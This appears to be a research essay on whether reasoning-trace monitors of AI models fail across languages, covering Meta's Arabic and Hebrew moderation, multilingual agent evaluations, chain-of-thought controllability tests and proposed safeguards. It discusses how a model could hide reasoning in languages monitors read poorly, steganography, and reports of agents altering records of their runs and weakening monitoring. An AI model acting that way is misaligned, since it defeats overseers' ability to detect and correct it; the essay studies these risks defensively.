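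The next weak point was human review. Arabic dialects differ a good deal, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. BSR lists this as a possible cause for Meta to investigate but did not establish how often it happened. Any resulting mistakes could have spread, because the Arabic classifiers learned from reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who mistook a harmless Palestinian phrase for a threat could teach the classifier to flag that phrase.

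Hebrew reviewers were more likely to understand what they read, since Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. But Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Cases then rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

The errors went in both directions in both languages:

| Language | Wrongful removals and penalties | Violations that Meta missed |
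| --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | More per user than in Hebrew | Included incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas |
| Hebrew | Affected some Israeli accounts | More than in Arabic, largely for lack of a classifier and staff |

Many errors had lasting effects. A wrongful removal added a strike to the user's account, which could make later posts less visible. The strike stayed unless the user appealed. In one case, a contractor took terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Almost any Arabic speaker could have caught the mistake, but Meta's process didn't require anyone to check.

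The comparison between the languages is less certain than the individual cases. BSR adjusted for the number of speakers but had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, and Meta had no specific measure of the violations it missed. Trace monitoring has the same problem, because a developer can check alerts for false alarms but can't count the misbehaviour that never triggered an alert. The developer can, however, have a model misbehave on purpose in each language and count how many cases the monitor catches.

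BSR found no sign that Meta's staff meant to favour either side. The unequal results came from ordinary decisions about classifiers, staffing and legal risk. A developer that builds its monitor in English first could easily make similar decisions.

### What Meta has changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 as fully implemented and one as in progress, and says it will take no further action on the other four. The count of 16 is generous because it includes four things Meta had already done by September 2022, and because Meta's definition of "complete" allows for partial implementation.

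The most relevant change is a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritizes routing them to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the launch. The update discusses only the five recommendations still open in mid-2024 and gives no figures on how well Hebrew classifiers now work.

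Meta dropped a plan to give users more specific reasons for penalties in the few areas where it doesn't already do so. Citing limited resources, it also decided not to track the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. This will make it harder to tell whether moderation protects each group equally well.

One of the world's richest companies took three and a half years after the crisis to start sending text in Arabic dialects to people who could read them, even though this is an obvious remedy. AI developers may be quicker, since they have fewer alerts to assign, but they would be unwise to wait for a serious alert in Korean, for example, before finding a reviewer who reads it.

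According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), reviewers may also have a tool that highlights slurs and dangerous organisations by region, and notes that explain certain terms. A similar glossary could help people read traces that mix languages, but it would help less with language drift, where the vocabulary is inconsistent.

### Figures by language under the Digital Services Act

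The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how accurate their automated moderation systems are and how many human moderators they have for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

Moderation capacity can differ greatly between languages, as with English and Estonian. In its reports for the second half of 2025, Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, with 4% working only in English. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian in the first half of 2024, out of 6,354 in the EU. If each worked 40 hours a week, an average of 1.4 would have been on duty at any time (240 hours of work over a 168-hour week), before holidays and illness. The Meta and TikTok figures come from different companies and periods, so they don't give a ratio between the two languages.

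About 1.1 million people speak Estonian, roughly 0.25% of the EU's population, yet Estonian had only 0.09% of TikTok's moderators. TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish, but it was still able to claim that it covered at least one official language of every member state, because English is an official language of both Malta and Ireland. An AI developer could make a similar claim about a monitor that reads English, but the monitor would be of little use for a trace in Maltese.

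TikTok's total EU moderation staff has since fallen by about 41%, to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Companies also differ in how they divide moderators among languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025) found that languages of the Global South received, on average, 55% of English's allocation on YouTube but 7.5% on Twitter/X. The languages Twitter/X neglected accounted for an average of 31% of tweets in countries where they are official.

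Accuracy by language is harder to compare because many platforms didn't report it properly. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use a common EU template, from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (The paper describes LinkedIn's figures in one place as covering 22 languages and in another as being by country.)

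Results by country are a poor substitute for results by language. Estonia has many Russian speakers, so a good result for Estonia could hide a poor one for Estonian. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content. A company that doesn't record the language can't tell which languages its classifier is failing in, and the same would be true of an AI developer that didn't record the languages in each trace.

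The overall figures also show why asking for "accuracy" can be misleading. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items the system flags.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
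| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Suppose a million posts include 1,000 that break the rules. A system with Facebook's recall and precision would catch 520 of them and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. With about 502 mistakes in total, its accuracy would be 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, even though it missed almost half the violations. Misbehaviour in traces is also rare, so a developer that reported only its monitor's accuracy in each language would hide the same kind of failure.

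YouTube's recall was 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, which suggests that the platforms, or even two teams at one company, aren't measuring the same thing. The volume of moderation decisions may also be hard to compare across platforms, although the European Commission says the template makes this easy. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn reported 4.01 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the EU's database of individual decisions, which should have the same number, had only 0.15 million.

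The language skills of human staff matter most for text that software can't judge alone. Automation removed 81% of the 23.8 million posts and other items that Facebook took down in the EU in the first half of 2025, not counting advertisements and sales listings. The share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. Whether a post is a threat often depends on tone and context, and so does the meaning of a remark in a model's reasoning trace about getting round a test. Monitoring traces is therefore probably more like moderating violence and incitement than moderating spam.

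### Joint tests of chat models in ten languages

Government bodies from several countries, including AISI, work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu.

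The full set had 699 prompts, which covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Annotators with expertise in each language then did the same. They disagreed with the judge most often in these languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and annotators |
| --- | --- |
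| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The rate was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. The ranking doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese had the highest rate and Swahili had one of the lowest. Differences between annotators may explain part of the variation. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had one. In one case, a user gave a named person's address and asked about running a DNA test on that person's hair. The model explained what the test needed and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer, but the annotators rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. Annotators elsewhere might have decided differently.

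The test material also varied by language. Outside English, the judge disagreed with people most on jailbreaks, and the Cantonese set had none. The models rarely answered entirely in Cantonese, and one gave 50% of its answers in English and 42% in Mandarin. The low disagreement rate for Cantonese is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge reads Cantonese. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so the 8.3% disagreement rate probably comes mostly from differences over what counts as a refusal.

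Disagreements most often arose when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted the warning and overlooked the rest. In a French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The judge decided that the attack had failed, even though the reply contained the password.

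The judge often missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the answer. Such errors were more likely in Farsi, where refusals often start with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt no can seem rude. Accepting a harmful answer would worry an overseer more. A model answering in Farsi refused a request for defence secrets but then recommended messaging apps such as Telegram for sharing such information, and the judge accepted the answer.

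Annotators need more than fluency to judge some cases. The Cantonese annotator, who worked in Canada, noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything there because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. AISI's *RealityTest*, a June 2026 benchmark covering text and speech in five languages, tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It bases its questions on how real users ask, which is a step towards more natural prompts.

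### Joint tests of agents in nine languages

The network's next multilingual exercise is closer to trace monitoring because the judges read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two agents in each language on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. They used the same languages as the earlier test, but added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

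Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, an ordinary request carried an unnoticed risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agents wrote out their reasoning before using simulated tools. Two AI judges and, separately, human annotators then read the whole record and decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

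The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. According to its developer, the smaller judge supports only English, which may explain some of its errors.

In the languages with the highest disagreement rates, the AI judges agreed with the human annotators about as often as a judge that failed every task without reading it. On average, one agent passed about 46% of tasks and the other about 23%, so a judge that failed everything would have disagreed with the annotators on roughly 35% of tasks, or somewhat more after excluding the cases that people couldn't classify.

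The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Agents sometimes began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, which human annotators counted as a failure and some judges counted as a pass. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

Disagreement was generally higher than in the chat test, but Seah and colleagues warn that the two tests used different models, tasks and languages. Records of agents are also harder for people to judge. The annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious, for instance whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

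These results needn't conflict with Demirkiran and Ernstberger's finding that the language of a request barely affected frontier monitors, because their test left the rest of the record in English. The network translated the tasks and parts of the tools, and one of its agents nearly always answered in the task's language, so the network's judges had much less English to rely on.

Translation may also have caused some of the errors. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and annotators then had to decide whether the agent had behaved safely or had simply been unable to finish the task. The organisers also machine-translated the judges' instructions, so a judge may have misunderstood the rules rather than the agent's behaviour. A developer does not need to translate the instructions, because it can give its monitor English ones whatever language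 the trace is in. Running the same judges on the same records with English instructions would show how much of the disagreement remains.

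## Behavioural tests: whether a model could use a language gap deliberately

In the joint government tests of agents, AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. If models change language only out of habit, a developer can treat the languages a monitor handles poorly as gaps in coverage and fix them one at a time. A model that chose its language with the monitor in mind would be a bigger problem, because its misbehaviour would tend to occur in the languages the monitor handles worst.

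To use a language gap deliberately, three things would have to be true:

- The model reasons well enough in some language to carry out the task.
- The monitor reads that language worse than the model writes it.
- The model chooses the language because something is watching it.

There is plenty of evidence that models usually reason less accurately in languages with little training text. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) cites recent comparisons that found persistent weaknesses in long reasoning outside English.

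There is less evidence about monitors. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the language of a request barely affected frontier monitors but did affect small ones. No study seems to have compared how well a model writes its reasoning in each language with how well a monitor reads the same traces.

There is least evidence about why a model picks a language. Models do notice when they are being observed, but none of the following results is about which language they used. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. They may have done so without intending to hide anything.

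### The argument from overlapping weaknesses

The main reassuring argument is that models tend to reason poorly in the languages their monitors read poorly. The monitors are also language models, and both learned from text that contains a great deal of English and Chinese but very little Yoruba. A model that switched to reasoning in Yoruba would lose much of its ability to do the task. If it switched to Chinese, it would keep most of that ability, but the monitor could probably read it easily.

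The loss of ability can be severe, as Qwen3-4B's broken Swahili derivations showed. The monitor's task is also easier in one respect, because it only has to detect that something is wrong, while the model has to carry out a whole chain of steps correctly.

A switch of language also attracts attention, and Emmons and colleagues think a monitor should flag an unexpected one as an anomaly. They allow for innocent exceptions, such as translation tasks and models that mostly reason in one language whatever the task. Software can usually detect that a trace has moved into Swahili even if no monitor understands Swahili. The flag is less useful, though, for a model that mixes languages as often as QwQ-32B-Preview did on Chinese prompts.

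### Where the argument is weak

The argument is about which languages are weak, and we can infer little from it about how weak each model is in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model keeps 90% of its English accuracy when it reasons in Swahili, while a small monitor detects only half as much in Swahili as in English. Both are weaker in Swahili, but the model can still work in it and the monitor misses a lot.

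Developers have good reason to use small monitors, since a monitor may have to read everything another model writes. Most of the evidence for poor reasoning in low-resource languages comes from small models, and frontier models' reasoning probably suffers less. The argument is therefore weakest when a small monitor oversees a frontier model. A developer can avoid much of this problem by using a stronger monitor.

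The difference between languages may also shrink. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes models trained to reason in several languages, including Swahili and Chinese. Copying a block of middle layers into them from a model trained to reason in English closed most of the remaining gap in accuracy, and the traces stayed in the intended language. This would help people who want to read a model's reasoning in Swahili, but it would weaken the reassuring argument unless monitors also improved in Swahili.

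Easy tasks are another weak point, because a model can manage a few reasoning steps even in a language it handles badly. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026), found that models had slightly more control over their traces on easy tasks. They think this is because the model can do the work internally, which leaves the written reasoning free to vary. They tested this only on Claude models, which they say are too few for a clear conclusion. Consistent with this, Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

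Switching languages may add little on the easiest tasks, because if a model can do something harmful without written reasoning, there is nothing in the trace to put into another language. Language matters most for tasks that are hard enough to require written steps but easy enough for the model to do while reasoning in a weaker language. Nobody has measured how wide that range is. The easiest tasks in it are dropping out as models such as GPT-6 Astra solve harder problems without written reasoning, while better multilingual reasoning would add harder tasks.

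The argument doesn't cover language drift, because it assumes that the model and the monitor learned a language from similar text. The odd uses of "marinade" and "vantage" in OpenAI's traces arose during the training of particular models. Sullivan and Koller found that even sibling runs of the same small model could have trouble interpreting each other's traces. However, Apollo could not find consistent meanings for most of this vocabulary, so it is unlikely to be a private code.

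### Control over what a trace contains

A model that chose its language deliberately would be controlling its own trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how well models can do this in general. OpenAI defines controllability as a model's ability to control properties of its trace in ways that reduce monitorability.

It is difficult to measure this under realistic incentives to evade a monitor, so OpenAI and its collaborators used a proxy. Their test, CoT-Control, gives a model a problem together with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The score is a simple proportion:

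controllability = number of traces that follow the instruction ÷ number of traces tested

CoT-Control has 14,076 tasks, with problems from established tests of science, general knowledge and programming. The instructions are to leave something out, add something or change the style, for example by writing only in lower case.

Thirteen frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% at following such instructions in their traces, and did much better in their final answers. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 61.9% of the time in its answers and 2.7% of the time in its traces. The models generally understood what they were being asked to do. Often a model noted in its trace that it was breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

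Control increased with model size but fell when models reasoned for longer, worked on harder problems or were trained with reinforcement learning. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during its training on maths. Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised control by up to 4 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but not relative to the scores, which mostly started very low.

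OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to trace monitoring at the time. It said nobody yet understood why control was so low, and promised to report the score for its future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

CoT-Control apparently does not constrain which language a model reasons in. Its published examples concern wording, letter case and added phrases. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), working with METR, compared it with an older test that does include language, and wrote that the only instruction the two tests closely share is to use capital letters.

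### Language seems easier to control than wording

The older test is *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It has 300 questions, each with one of six kinds of instruction. One kind tells the model to reason only in a named language, chosen at random from English, French, Arabic, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. The researchers tested six open-weight models and found, as in CoT-Control, that the models had far less control over their reasoning traces than over their answers.

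| Test | Model | Followed in the trace | Followed in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoT-Control | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 61.9% |
| ReasonIF | Average of six open-weight models | 15.6% | 57.3% |
| ReasonIF | Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 78.7% |

The exception was language instructions, which every model followed in more than 27% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1 followed every time. None of the six models ever reasoned in capital letters or in JSON, a data format, when told to. The 300 questions were split among six kinds of instruction, so each percentage rests on only about 50 traces. About one in seven language instructions asked for English, so a model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would have scored about 14%. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that models control their language much better than their letter case.

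This limits how reassuring CoT-Control's results are about language. A model that can't keep the word "chromosome" out of its trace may still be able to write the whole trace in Russian. But all seven languages in ReasonIF have plenty of text available, and a capable monitor should be able to read them. Control was much weaker in Swahili, where R1-Distill-32B mostly fell back on English in Qi and colleagues' tests. Models therefore seem to control their reasoning language best when it is one a monitor can easily read.

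A little training can increase this control. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open-weight models, each on 240 examples of following ReasonIF's instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control, which was not part of the training, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. In one comparison, GPT-OSS-120B had to reason in French about a simple maths problem. Before fine-tuning, it wrote that it should reason in French but failed to do so, and afterwards it succeeded. The model could probably reason in French already, since 240 examples are too few to teach it the language.

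A model with more control over the language it reasons in isn't necessarily harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested twelve models on eight kinds of instruction, including one to reason in Spanish. Models that were good at changing the style of their reasoning traces, including the language, also tended to be good at adding things to them (the average correlation among these six abilities was 0.61). The ability to leave things out was separate, and its average correlation with the others was −0.29.

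The researchers then compared these scores with how well a monitor could read the same models' ordinary reasoning. In one test, the monitor had to identify which physics theorems a model had used. It tended to do better with models that had more control over style and additions (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74) and worse with models that were better at leaving out a word (−0.55) or avoiding the first person (−0.37). With only twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the negative results are only suggestive. The pattern was less clear in the other monitoring tests.

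Still, there is no evidence here that a model's ability to reason in Spanish on request is a warning sign in itself. Van Deventer and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion. They also found that low control scores partly reflect models' tendency to keep to their usual opening words, so such tests may underestimate how much control models have later in a reasoning trace.

### Newer models have more control

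A recent model had the highest score in CoT-Control. Nishimura-Gasparian gives scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and notes that OpenAI seemed unsure why the scores had risen.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can each increase controllability. In the March result, reinforcement learning reduced it. The results may differ because the effect depends on what a model practises. OLMo's training covered only maths, where nothing rewards a model for following instructions about its reasoning. Commercial models are trained with reinforcement learning on many more kinds of task, some of which may reward habits that carry over to the reasoning trace. Controllability is one of two imperfect proxies on which OpenAI bases its expectation that models will become harder to monitor.

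The AI Security Institute's (AISI) report of December 2026 also found an increase. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to tests with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in real use. In Van Deventer's results, omission was the kind of control that sometimes went with worse monitorability, so the finding is a reason for concern about traces in general, but it is not direct evidence about a model's choice of language.

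More direct measures also show that traces have become less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which says that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The quoted passage does not attribute this to language.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All these tests measure whether a model can shape its trace when asked, not whether it would do so unasked. A model that reasons in French at a user's request is being helpful, and may never change language to avoid a monitor. Chen and colleagues say current models seem to lack reasons to evade monitors. Even a model with a reason might fail to evade them because it is unreliable, or might honestly report what it is doing.

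The tests can also miss an ability. Nishimura-Gasparian points out that a model could control its trace for its own reasons even if it doesn't do so when a prompt instructs it to. In an online discussion of CoT-Control, a reader asked whether later Claude models scored lower than earlier ones because they were failing on purpose. One of the researchers thought this unlikely, and guessed that the later models had gone through more reinforcement learning and that the earlier ones may have had training that acted directly on their traces.

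Real misbehaviour is better evidence of what models tend to do. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. 凤凰网 reports that the agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and that METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. However, these cases are not a fair sample, because an agent that hid its reasoning well would be less likely to be reported.

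Jordan Taylor, the first author of AISI's December report, gave a similar assessment in a personal note in May 2026. Taylor thought that overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for example through their traces or because the systems admit it, but that oversight may be easy only for now.

### Whether any model has switched language to hide something

There appears to be no documented case of a model switching languages to hide something, although the search for one was not exhaustive. Most of the switching that researchers have observed has ordinary explanations. Training that rewards only correct answers reinforces whatever language tends to accompany them, and models often use a foreign word because it is shorter or more precise.

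The pattern of switches also fits these explanations better than concealment. A model trying to hide its reasoning should switch to languages the monitor reads badly, but the switches that researchers have counted in detail were mostly between Chinese and English, which monitors read best. It should also switch more when it has something to hide, but switching increased with the difficulty of maths problems and logic puzzles, on which the models had nothing obvious to hide. In GPT-5.3-Codex, foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

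None of this rules out a rare deliberate switch among many accidental ones. To find one, researchers would need to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a monitor disclosed to it, and compare the language of its traces. CoT-Control made this kind of comparison for wording and style, but no published test seems to have done so for language.

Training could also produce the same result even if the model did not intend it or know that a monitor existed. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its trace, and the monitor misses more misbehaviour in Korean than in English. Misbehaving attempts in Korean will escape the penalty more often, so reinforcement learning will make Korean more common in such attempts, much as rewards for correct answers made English more common in the Luxembourg experiment. There is no known example involving language, but OpenAI's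 experiment with penalising "bad thoughts" shows that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intent.

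## Proposed safeguards that do not depend on one readable language

A developer is unlikely to make its monitor equally good in every language, and training a model against that monitor could push misbehaviour into the languages the monitor handles worst. Researchers have proposed several safeguards that don't rely on the model writing in one readable language. Some convert the trace into clear text or read the model's internal activations, while others limit what the model can do regardless of what it writes. Most of these proposals have had little or no testing across languages.

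### A model that rewrites traces

Ordinary machine translation works only for languages that people use, so it can't handle language drift. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz proposes training a translator for one particular reasoning model. The translator starts as a copy of the finished reasoning model, so it should be able to interpret any odd wording that model has developed. The method also needs a base model, a copy of the reasoning model saved before RLVR, when it still reasoned in ordinary language.

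The translator receives a question, the reasoning model's trace and its answer, and writes a new trace. The base model then scores how likely it would have been to write that trace and give that answer itself. In its simplest form, the translator's reward is:

reward = ln P(new trace | question) + ln P(answer | question, new trace)

Both probabilities come from the base model, and training updates only the translator. The first term penalises padding and wording that is improbable under the base model, and the second penalises a trace that leads to a different answer.

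Neither term compares the new trace with the original. Suppose a maths question comes with a note that gives the answer, and the reasoning model decides, in its own odd wording, to copy the note. The base model might give an honest rewriting of this a probability of 0.001, and an invented derivation a probability of 0.02. If the right answer then follows with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the rewards are −6.96 and −4.02. Training would favour the invented derivation. (Real traces have far smaller probabilities, but the comparison works in the same way.)

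Schulz acknowledges that the reward may not capture the model's actual reasoning. Because the translator has no room to plan before it writes, Schulz hopes it will report what it finds instead of making something up. The roadmap is a research plan and contains no results.

The design has practical advantages. A developer could run the translator only in high-risk situations and otherwise let the model reason in whatever way works best. The translator would also be outside the reasoning model's training, so rewards for correct answers would not affect how the translator writes.

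Even a good translator would not make every trace readable. Schulz distinguishes language drift from steganography, in which a model hides a message in normal-looking text, for example through its choice of synonyms. A developer looking for such messages would have to translate traces that look ordinary. Schulz also describes "alien reasoning", which relies on concepts that people don't have, so it has no simple translation.

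Some reasoning may never become text. According to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, GPT-6 Astra repeats calculations internally in a way that may hide some or all of its reasoning, and a design called HybridAgent writes out only its tool calls and final outputs. A translator for such a system would have to work from internal activations. Schulz intends the method to also cover this case, but translating activations is probably much harder than translating odd English.

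### Making the model use the rewriting

Another approach in the roadmap is to have a frozen model paraphrase the trace while the reasoning model is still working, and make the reasoning model continue from the paraphrase. A developer could replace the paraphraser with a translator into English. If the translator lost an important step, the reasoning model would tend to get the answer wrong, so accuracy would provide some check on the translation. Accuracy would not reveal the loss of a remark that has no effect on the answer, such as a comment about being watched. Schulz also cites an experiment in which two models trained against a paraphraser still learned to pass hidden messages through it.

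Schulz proposes trusted KV caching to prevent drift. As a model writes, it stores internal calculations about each earlier token and refers back to them. The model being trained would still choose each new token, but the stored calculations would come from a frozen copy that had not been through RLVR. If the trained model started to use "marinade" in a private sense, the frozen copy would still process it as the ordinary English word, making the private meaning harder to use later.

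This would not keep a model in English, because the frozen copy can process Chinese too. It would also take extra computing power, and Schulz thinks some hidden reasoning would remain possible.

### Who checks the translation

A person who reads both languages can check whether a translation matches the original trace, but this doesn't establish that the original reflected what led the model to its answer. Random checks are also likely to miss the rare sentences that matter most. If one trace in 10,000 contains a remark about misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. Even if the reader found no translation errors in those 300 traces, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, and the errors could be concentrated in the kind of sentence the sample missed.

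In a more useful test, native speakers would write remarks such as "I'll skip the test and report that it passed", insert them into real traces and count how many keep their meaning in translation. Planted remarks may be clearer than real ones, so the test would probably overestimate how well the translator works.

Bilingual checks don't work for language drift, because no person knows the second language. Schulz proposes a test with a known answer, in which researchers would train a model to replace certain words according to a code and then check whether the translator recovers the original words. If it did, they would try more elaborate codes. But success would only show that a translator can reverse a consistent code, and Apollo found no consistent meaning for much of the odd vocabulary in OpenAI's traces.

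A second, independent translation can reveal some errors. Suppose each of two translators omits the detail an overseer needs from 10% of traces. If their errors are unrelated, both will omit it from only 1% of traces, and comparing the translations will reveal the other omissions. If half of each translator's errors occur in the same traces, both will omit it from 5%, and the matching translations may falsely reassure the overseer. Translators trained on similar text are likely to share errors, especially with idioms and in languages with few examples to learn from.

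Independence is even harder to achieve with Schulz's design. If the reasoning model tends to hide things, a translator copied from it may do the same, and so may a second copy. Schulz suggests starting from the base model instead, but it would start with no knowledge of the wording it has to translate.

### Detectors that read activations

A simple detector, or probe, multiplies each of a model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

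score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers train an activation-based detector by collecting a model's activations from examples of, say, honest and deceptive behaviour, and finding weights that give the deceptive examples higher scores. Because the detector scores activations rather than words, it could work in a language missing from its training examples, provided the model represents deception similarly in both languages.

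There is some reason to expect detectors to transfer between languages. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used many of the same internal features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite, and it used language-specific features to produce the answer in the language of the prompt. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so detectors may transfer better in larger models. The Latin-script words in R1-70B's hidden layers when it worked on Hindi puzzles also suggest that much of its processing does not depend on the language of the prompt.

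There is similar evidence about refusals. A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations that distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it accepts. *Safety Kernel* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that receive harmful requests in different languages, cites *Refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages*, which reports that a direction found with English prompts also controls refusals in other languages.

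An English detector can fail in Swahili even if the model represents deception similarly in both languages. Suppose honest English traces score about 0, deceptive ones score about 2, and the detector flags any trace that scores above 1. The table shows two things that could happen in Swahili.

| Case | Honest traces | Deceptive traces | Result with the English threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
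| English | 0 | 2.0 | Most traces sorted properly |
| Swahili, weaker signal | 0 | 0.8 | Most deception missed |
| Swahili, all scores 1.2 higher | 1.2 | 3.2 | Most honest traces flagged |

A new threshold would largely fix the last case. It would help less in the middle case, where the average scores for honest and deceptive traces are closer together, so more of the individual scores overlap. Either way, the developer needs some labelled examples in Swahili, though far fewer than training a Swahili classifier from scratch would require.

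No one seems to have published error rates across many languages for a detector of deception or sabotage trained on English traces. Results on refusals are a limited substitute, because a refusal depends mostly on what the user asks for, whereas deception depends on what the model is trying to do. The hardest part of building such a detector is finding reliable examples of deception to train it on, which is already difficult in English.

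Detectors could have an advantage over translation in handling language drift, because they don't depend on words having a settled meaning. But the training that changes a model's wording also changes its activations, so a developer would have to retest the detector after each major round of training. Language also becomes a barrier again once the detector raises an alert. In OpenAI's system, probes are the first layer, and the AI reviewer and human staff who handle alerts still have to read the text.

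### Why no check can be perfect

The remaining proposals try to make a system safe even when nobody can tell what the model intends. 蕃新聞 quotes Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella as saying that the most trustworthy system is one that can still operate safely when people can't fully trust its model.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give a mathematical reason for taking this approach. They prove that no algorithm can always predict whether a language model agent connected to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. Therefore, no monitor can catch every dangerous program while letting every harmless one through.

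Determining whether an agent's program will do harm is closely related to Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose an agent writes a program that does a long calculation and then deletes a company's backups. The program deletes the backups only if the calculation finishes, and no general method can determine, for every possible calculation, whether it will finish. A perfect translation of the agent's reasoning would not help, because the same problem exists in English.

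Monitors can still be useful. The theorem does not establish how often a monitor will be wrong on the programs agents actually write, and a cautious monitor can block anything it can't analyse, though it will also block some harmless work. Real computers also have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that under these limits the question can be answered in principle, but that answering it is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

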